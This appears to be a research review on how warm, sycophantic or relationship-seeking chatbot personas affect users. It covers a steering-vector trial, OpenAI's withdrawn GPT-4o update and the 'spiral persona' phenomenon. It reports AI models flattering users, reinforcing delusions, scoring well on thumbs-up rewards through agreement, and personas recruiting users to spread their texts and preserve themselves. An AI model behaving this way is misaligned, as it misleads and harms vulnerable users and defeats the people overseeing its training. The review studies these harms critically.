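These results fit together if warmth affects people partly by making a model more agreeable. Suppose a man starts an argument with his sister but is certain that she owes him an apology. A chatbot trained to be warm may be more likely to tell him he is right. He then feels surer of himself, puts off calling her and goes back to the chatbot the next time he and his sister fight. The same chatbot might do badly at persuading him of anything new, such as a position on a city budget.

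Each part of this story has some experimental support, but no experiment has tested the whole. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that models trained for warmth agree more with false beliefs, although Shi and colleagues dispute how much of the damage is due to warmth. Cheng and colleagues showed that agreement makes people surer of themselves and more inclined to return, but they got the agreement by instructing the models directly. It is an inference that warmth training would affect users in the same way, but a reasonable one, since Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs that their warm models approved too readily of users' actions in personal advice. Something similar may happen in real products, as OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

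In Cheng's experiments, agreement brought people back, and a model can agree with someone in a flat, mechanical style. The experiments therefore don't show that a friendly tone by itself has this effect.

None of these experiments varied both model size and warmth and measured the effect on people. Ibrahim and colleagues varied both but tested only the models' answers. In Yazan's budget experiment and Cheng's live chats, every participant talked to the same capable model. A study could separate the effects of size and warmth by assigning four groups of people to the original and warm versions of the two Llama models.

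Taking someone's side may not require much reasoning. Like the farewell experiment with Jessie, Cheng's reading experiments used fixed texts. They changed people's judgments more than the live chats did. But those readers were imagining someone else's dispute, and experiments with a single reply cannot show how people would respond to a weak model's approval, or to a friendly tone, after weeks of use.

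## A month-long trial of a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot relationship-seeking for some people, so that it behaved as if it were building a personal bond, and cold and formal for others. Everyone talked to the same model, Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, so differences between the groups should come from the persona and not from how well the model reasons.

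### Turning a trait up or down

As a language model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it can choose the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one of these layers to push its replies towards a trait:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the strength. If $h$ begins 0.2, −1.0, 0.5 and $v$ begins 0.4, 0.2, −0.6, a strength of 0.5 changes the start of the list to 0.4, −0.9, 0.2. A negative strength subtracts the vector and pushes the model towards the opposite trait. The model behaves as usual when the strength is zero.

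The researchers found the vector using about 16,000 examples, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. For example, if a user mentions that she has painted her kitchen, the chatbot might reminisce about choosing colors for a first apartment in one reply and say how long paint takes to dry in the other. The researchers kept the model's parameters fixed and trained the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

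Written instructions could have produced similar personas, but users can get a model to stop following them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a chat, the instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. That test used a stronger setting than the trial did, so participants may have been able to change the trial's milder personas more.

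Steering left the model's abilities largely intact. In a pilot study, 297 people rated the chatbot as more relationship-seeking as steering strength increased, but their ratings of its coherence showed no clear trend. At the strengths used in the trial, most scores on 12 standard tests of areas such as knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's.

Sycophancy changed much more, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot therefore probably got more agreement as well as more friendliness, and the trial can't separate their effects. This matters because in Cheng's experiments agreement made people more inclined to return to a chatbot, while a friendly tone had no clear effect.

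### Twenty conversations

Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to debate British policy. Finally, they randomized whether the chatbot read summaries of a participant's earlier conversations or started afresh each day, with half the participants in each group.

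Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after each one and answered questions about attachment every Friday. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and about 87% of them completed a follow-up survey about a month later. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, so the groups may have differed from the start. Comparisons between personas are much more reliable than comparisons between a month of conversations and a single conversation.

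The table shows the average for the two relationship-seeking strengths minus the average for the two relationship-avoiding ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
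| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious | +4.9 |

These figures do not compare a friendly chatbot with an ordinary one, so some of each difference may come from the cold versions putting people off.

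### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette he will hardly enjoy. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad they were when the week's conversations ended.

People initially liked the relationship-seeking chatbot more than the relationship-avoiding one, but it lost most of that advantage. They rated it 11 points more engaging after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding chatbot rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, these changes add up to a fall of 3.2 points and a rise of 3.6, so slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding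 chatbot.

Developers who train models on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly persona in the long run.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking chatbot. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the ending more than a steadily growing bond. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In the single-conversation study, the persona had no clear effect on this likelihood a month later.

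To test attachment through behavior, the researchers also told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye, which took extra time, and finishing at once. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had had one conversation, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. The paper describes the month-long group as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, which overstates the difference.

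The evidence that persona had an effect is weaker in this test than in the questionnaires. People said goodbye most often to the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, but many also did so with the coldest version, so the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was not significant. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

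### The strength with the largest effect

The researchers borrowed the idea of a dose-response curve from pharmacology, where it shows how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. They fitted curves of the form

$$f(\lambda) = a\lambda + b\lambda^2 + c\lambda^3$$

For engagement and attachment, $a$ was positive while $b$ and $c$ were negative. With the invented values $a=10$, $b=-3$ and $c=-6$, the effects at the five strengths from −1 to 1 are −7, −5, 0, 3.5 and 1. The effect rises as the chatbot becomes friendlier, then drops at full strength.

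In the trial, a strength of 0.5 was also the most effective of the five for engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. The differences in the table above average this strength with the less effective full strength, so they understate the effect of moderate relationship-seeking. Kirk's group compares the drop at full strength to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Incoherent replies are an unlikely explanation for the drop, given the pilot results.

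Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *CompanionSim*, found a broader dislike of such behavior. They simulated 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot did things such as validate the user, claim to have emotions or use endearments. In two studies, with 628 Americans and then 3,646 people in four countries, these behaviors made readers like and trust the chatbot less. But the participants were reading someone else's conversation, and a message that pleases its recipient may embarrass an onlooker. Kirk's participants talked to the chatbot themselves and preferred a moderate amount of friendliness to none.

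Commercial models have been moving towards that level. Kirk's team gave 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release. The median model from 2025 matched Llama steered at a strength of about 0.28, roughly halfway between the ordinary Llama and the version with the largest effect. The team took the prompts from the set it had built to test its vector, so everyday requests might produce less friendly replies and a smaller trend.

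### Friendship, consciousness and memory

The persona had its largest effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend. On average they still considered it more of a tool, but those with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend". This difference appeared by the end of the first week and then stayed about the same.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made AI assistants in general seem more conscious to participants. It also strengthened their belief that AI assistants really are conscious, though by less, and most still believed that AI isn't conscious. The assigned topics were personal matters and British policy, so the chatbot's manner is a more likely cause than any argument about consciousness. After a single conversation, the persona had no clear effect on this belief.

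Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect. It moved people about 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, but it did not make the chatbot more likeable or improve well-being. People did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Friendliness alone could also make a chatbot seem to have a memory. Among people whose chatbot had none, those with a relationship-seeking version rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a colder one.

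*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, supports the finding on memory. In the trial, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile based on a survey, and some had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but neither memory nor a profile made a clear difference. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, though they did not report opening up more.

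Over the four weeks of Kirk's trial, by contrast, people felt less and less understood, especially by relationship-seeking chatbots. The two results may be compatible, because a sense of closeness could grow for a few days and then fade. The Google DeepMind trial ended after five conversations, the point at which Kirk's participants first answered questions about attachment.

### One extra case per 23 people

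Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat rising wanting combined with falling liking as a sign of dependency. To compare personas, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

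$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{rate in the exposed group} - \text{rate in the comparison group}}$$

There was one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25.4% of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 21.0% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

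"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern because the classification used only the direction of each change. Somebody whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point counts the same as somebody who felt miserable without the chatbot. Relationship-seeking chatbots also started with higher ratings, which left more room for liking to fall. The evidence for one extra case in 23 is fairly weak too, with a p-value of 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

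Psychologists disagree about how to describe such bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. According to the review, people form meaningful connections with them, but there is no adequate evidence of true attachment or behavioral addiction. De Freitas considers the attachment real. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he argues that chatbots that appear distressed also appeal to people's urge to care for others. He predicts that pleading farewell messages will keep people chatting longer if they are already attached to the chatbot. Kirk's trial did not test this prediction, and it did not find people pursuing the chatbot despite serious harm, as happens in severe addiction.

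### No benefit to well-being

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely.

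Immediately after a conversation, relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Compared with the single-conversation group, people who discussed politics for a month were better off by a reported 0.09 standard deviations, while people who discussed personal matters were about the same. The researchers suggest that talking about personal problems may therefore be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. This interpretation relies on the comparison that was not randomized. The interval printed for the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

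The month-long study found that a friendly chatbot was no better for people than a cold one. Because every participant talked to a chatbot, the study can't show whether either was better than none. According to De Freitas, the strongest long-term research on whether companions replace human contact has the same limitation. Studies with other comparison groups have had mixed results. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion fared better than students who did not, and another in which texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

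*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again. A wish for companionship is unlikely to explain this, since 84% used AI mostly for productivity. People who ask ChatGPT for help with something like a spreadsheet may instead be missing out on conversations with colleagues.

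### Three weeks of agreement

The closest follow-up to Kirk's trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), varied how much the chatbot agreed with users, instead of how friendly it was. It assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. All three versions had the same instructions on tone.

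The sycophantic chatbot made participants feel more understood than the neutral one did, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, whereas it had faded in Kirk's trial. The two studies used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to tell why. By the end, participants felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot.

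They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, and the difference is small. As in Kirk's trial, the chatbot's style made no clear difference to emotional well-being.

The result makes it more plausible that part of Kirk's effect came from the extra sycophancy the steering vector produced. It also suggests why a company might keep such a persona. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but not more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

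### One model size

Kirk's trial is strong evidence that changing a chatbot's persona can change how attached people become while its capability stays nearly the same. It also shows that this does not require a leading model, since Llama was well behind the best systems at the time and, according to Kirk and colleagues, several orders of magnitude smaller.

But a trial with one model size provides no evidence about the effect of capability. A larger model with the same persona might have made people more attached, perhaps because it gave better advice or stayed consistent for longer. A much smaller one might have bored them within a week. The researchers had trained steering vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama before choosing the larger model, so much of the preparation for a comparison is already done.

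Older evidence suggests that a friendly manner can influence people even when the software is far less capable. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a computer agent's deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted it and whether they wanted to continue. The study predates large language models, so it shows that the effect doesn't depend on them, but not whether they make it stronger.

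Kirk's participants were also paid £12 an hour to keep talking, so the trial can't show how many would have come back on their own. The published results don't show whether people who grow attached to a chatbot are easier to persuade. Participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot each week, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers left those results for a separate paper.

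## GPT-4o: changes of personality in one model

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality several times while most ChatGPT users were using it. The model came out in May 2024, and over the next year OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, so the chatbot's manner could change while its name stayed the same. In April 2025, one of these updates made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

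### How the April update went wrong

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that come before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

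OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score, for instance, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favor agreeable replies. The update also made other changes, including some to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

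OpenAI has not published how it combines the signals, but a weighted average shows how this could happen:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,U$$

Here $P$ is a reply's score from the primary signal, $U$ is its score from user feedback, and $w$ is the weight on feedback. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT about his plan to quit his job and sell candles. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | $P$ | $U$ | $R$ at $w=0.2$ | $R$ at $w=0.3$ | $R$ at $w=0.4$ |
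|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how he will pay the rent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Calls the plan brave and brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Training pushes the model towards the reply with the higher score. If one change raises $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3, the sensible reply still scores higher. If a second change raises $w$ to 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, although neither change alone would have had this effect.

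OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. The model did well on the standard tests, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their reaction. Their reaction was weak evidence of quality, because the user tests counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn.

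In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Kirk's trial supports this explanation, since people's early preference for a friendly chatbot shrank over the month. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

### What the engagement tests showed

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the share of users who returned every day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had built many candidate versions for the April update and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. When OpenAI tried these on users, the users preferred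 the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, and ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. When one of them jokingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

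If the employees are right, people returned to an ordinary product more often when GPT-4o was more sycophantic, which neither Kirk's trial nor Cheng's experiments could show. But the article gives no return rates, and OpenAI said only that users liked the new version. HH also included changes to memory and attempts to improve its science and coding, so flattery may not explain the whole difference.

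OpenAI described the version it restored in the rollback as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the update from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, which suggests that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG despite its flattering manner because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before it. Since OpenAI was changing the model's abilities along with its persona, GPT-4o's history is not a clean experiment on persona.

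OpenAI had warnings before April. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a reason not to assume that a product was better because users came back to it every day, although, as with companion apps, it does not establish that heavy use caused the problems.

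### Users defend the older model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was better at reasoning, and removed the older model from most users' menus. De Freitas's group found that the share of negative posts about ChatGPT rose, and users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read them all. About 27% expressed attachment, for example by calling GPT-4o a friend or mourning it, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some posts did both. More than half of all the posts fit none of the study's categories, and about two-thirds of the rest expressed attachment.

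One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." This comes close to saying that charm can matter more than reasoning, but many complaints were about ability, since a model that reasons better can still be worse at what a particular person wants from it. People who used GPT-4o for creative work said GPT-5 was less imaginative and less reliable, and some had spent months learning how to get good results from the older model.

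Lai argues that the loss of choice turned these private complaints into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to make demands about users' rights (28% against 15%), but about equally likely to express grief. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced", 52% made such demands. In the abstract, Lai calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst", which is stronger than the evidence supports, because the study found an association within posts, and complaining that a company forced a change is already close to complaining about rights. The study identified only 72 posts with explicit language about lost choice, though its word lists missed many cases.

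The posts also came from just 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
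| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into these categories. A human researcher agreed moderately well with a panel of models on a sample of 200, and Wu had not finished checking the results. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that relationships, rights and quality all mattered to a large share of the people who posted.

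### The retirement and the 0.1%

In September 2025, after GPT-4o's return, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth, but reported that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In Wu's data, the protest peaked around this retirement rather than in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed the model.

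A share as small as 0.1% suggests that most people accepted the change or did not care which model answered them. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so if only a quarter of them used it on a given day, 0.1% would still be 200,000 people.

The figure may also understate how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o. If it includes people on the free plan, many of them could not choose the model. Others may have given up on it when the system began moving their emotional conversations to other models. In a separate analysis that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. Attachment strong enough to lead to protest seems to have been rare, but ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare reaction can affect a great many people.

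The campaign to bring back GPT-4o continued after the model was removed from ChatGPT. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report from October, describes many users joining an online question session with Altman to ask for GPT-4o back and complain that newer models had become stupid. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's parameters but not its training data or methods, which he compared to keeping the dish without asking for the recipe. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on 14 January 2027.

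### Was GPT-4o more empathetic?

Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten messages each, in which a user described problems such as grief, panic attacks or loneliness. The researchers ran every conversation five times on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of the GPT-5 generation. An automated tool scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

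| What the tool scored | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be chance. The other two differences were statistically significant. The newer models were better at detecting that somebody was in danger, but more likely to give advice that the tool rated as better left to a professional. The result the researchers consider most serious comes from a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

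Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's occasional brilliant replies and forgot the mediocre ones, because its scores varied more. This explanation is weak for empathy, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's but it did not attract a similar following. They answer that few people talked to o4-mini for company. That may be true, but then popularity cannot be evidence for their explanation either.

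The finding on empathy is also less decisive than the paper's title implies. All three models were told to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner, and average scores close to 9 left little room for a difference to show. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody had yet compared the tool's scores with those of human clinicians. The researchers also tested the models through the API. According to Wu, OpenAI never provided a permanent API copy of the later GPT-4o, so they may not have tested the version that users missed.

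In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. They had an open model play a user who believed in a conspiracy, had delusions or was developing a pseudoscientific theory. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand for 20 turns at a time and graded the replies, then did the same with replies from the API.

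In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per reply as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, raising emotional stakes, reinforcing delusions and giving harmful advice. GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per reply, and it flattered the user more often than it disagreed. The study used only 14 opening messages, and its two human graders agreed only moderately.

Together, the two studies suggest that people who said they missed GPT-4o's empathy may have missed its agreement and excitement. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel better understood than a neutral one with the same instructions on tone, which makes this more plausible. Nobody has tested the idea directly by letting GPT-4o's admirers talk to both models without knowing which was which.

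### Spiral personas

Some users went further than campaigning for GPT-4o and began publishing on behalf of characters it had played. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls these characters spiral personas. They claimed to have awakened, and they wrote at length about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez went through hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, and pieced together a typical course of events:

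- In April 2025, a user who had shown little interest in AI reported that their ChatGPT had "awakened".
- In May, the user introduced the character on Reddit, usually with a long manifesto that it had written. The user's earlier interests disappeared from their posts, and the relationship often became romantic.
- In June, the pair started a project. Many shared short texts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots, or longer files meant to preserve their own. Others set up forums, wrote about AI rights or published manifestos in the hope that future models would train on them.
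- In July, the chatbot was writing almost everything that some users posted. They also copied messages back and forth so that two characters could talk.
- In August, the activity declined, probably because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o.

The dates are approximate, and Lopez arranged the stages partly to make a clear story. She calls a relationship parasitic when it harms the user, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, and she thinks most of the relationships she found were parasitic. But she also thinks psychosis was the exception and many people came to little harm.

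This is the closest real example of an AI that gets people to supply abilities it lacks. The characters could not post on Reddit or build a website, so their users did it for them. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". The results were modest. Moderators of ordinary forums soon blocked the posts, and Lopez found the characters' plans for a successor to human civilization very silly. She counts the return of GPT-4o in August as a success for the model, but wonders whether it was only luck. A simpler explanation is that paying customers complained and OpenAI responded. In that case, people's fondness for the model still changed what OpenAI did, but the model need not have had a plan.

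### How much depended on GPT-4o

According to Lopez, GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases and kept them going more easily than other models. But most large models could sustain a character once it existed, and the chatbot often helped the user move it to another company's product. When she tried a few of the texts that users were sharing, about half brought out a similar character in GPT-5. She also found one person who seemed to have used only DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes the same themes among users of several companies' chatbots, though it draws partly on her research.

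GPT-4o's share of the cases is hard to interpret without knowing how many people used each model. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, and Lopez cites an estimate that it answered about 65% of ChatGPT's queries. Even if every model produced such characters equally often, GPT-4o would account for most of them. Her stronger evidence is that GPT-4o seemed to produce them unprompted, while other models did so only when a user tried to elicit them.

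The timing also suggests a link to a model update. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The rise began before the update that OpenAI later withdrew, so she suspects the 27 March update. ChatGPT's ability to remember past chats, which users often credit, also came too late, on 10 April.

The most persuasive version of GPT-4o in the *Science* study also dates from March 2025, but this does not show that the two effects had a common cause. In that study the model changed political opinions mainly by making many factual claims, whereas the spiral personas wrote mystical prose. OpenAI changed several things in March, including the model's abilities in math and coding, and the dates of Reddit posts are not enough to determine which change mattered. Users were also imitating one another by then, so a small change in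 the model could have caused a much larger change in what people posted.

A commenter on Lopez's post had spent about two months in what they described as a trance, convinced that the AI was connected to their brain. They had moved the same character between models, and it persisted in GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi but not in OpenAI's reasoning models. If others found the same, better reasoning might offer some protection against this kind of persona. However, this is one person's recollection, and companies may also have trained their reasoning models to behave differently.

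### The user's part in the persona

Lopez names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. She had no comparison group, so she cannot know how much more common these are among the affected users than among others on the same forums. She also looked for people who fit the pattern and could see only those who chose to post, so her evidence omits anyone who enjoyed a mystical conversation with ChatGPT and never mentioned it online.

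Users may also have shaped these characters more than they realized. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a person who asked a chatbot to play a prophet and help with mystical texts, and later came to identify the chatbot with a being from those texts. In another case, the chatbot influenced the user by dismissing the articles and friends' accounts the user brought that contradicted the idea of a sentient AI.

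*Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that users and the AI both contribute to distorted beliefs. The study examined 7,200 real conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a person's view of reality. In one group of these conversations, users presented themselves as prophets, shamans or gods and asked the AI to confirm it. The AI did so emphatically, and the users built more elaborate beliefs on each answer. Across the full set, most users built on what the AI had confirmed, and few checked it against anything else. Because the researchers selected the conversations for their potential to mislead, the study shows how such beliefs can grow but not how often they do.

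Several commenters on Lopez's post objected to the comparison with parasites. One pointed out that people who sincerely believe a chatbot is conscious and suffering have an ordinary reason to spread its messages, as members of a religion do. Lopez replied that many of them seemed to be motivated as much by a sense of their own importance, which the chatbot encouraged, as by kindness. Another commenter doubted that the chatbot had created this feeling, since grandiose beliefs are common in people prone to psychosis. Others had seen language models write in a similar mystical style years earlier, so GPT-4o may have made an existing tendency more common.

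Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) takes the comparison more literally and tries to derive predictions from it. In this analysis, an idea spreads through texts that both people and models can pick up, and the persona is only a symptom. A character can therefore be kind and sincere while the idea behind it spreads in ways that harm its users. How the idea spreads should affect how much harm it does. A character that depends on one person's company for months does better if that person stays well, but one that spreads through public posts can succeed even if it harms its user, as long as the posts go out first.

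Douglas expected distinct varieties to appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. One commenter argued that new cases had already stopped forming in large numbers when GPT-4o was removed. In the commenter's view, OpenAI's training had made one model prone to producing spiritual nonsense that pleased certain users, and the texts they passed around were mostly incidental. The commenter offered no count of cases. But a decline after GPT-4o's removal is easier to explain if the model mattered most, because the texts were still circulating and worked on other models about half the time in Lopez's small test.

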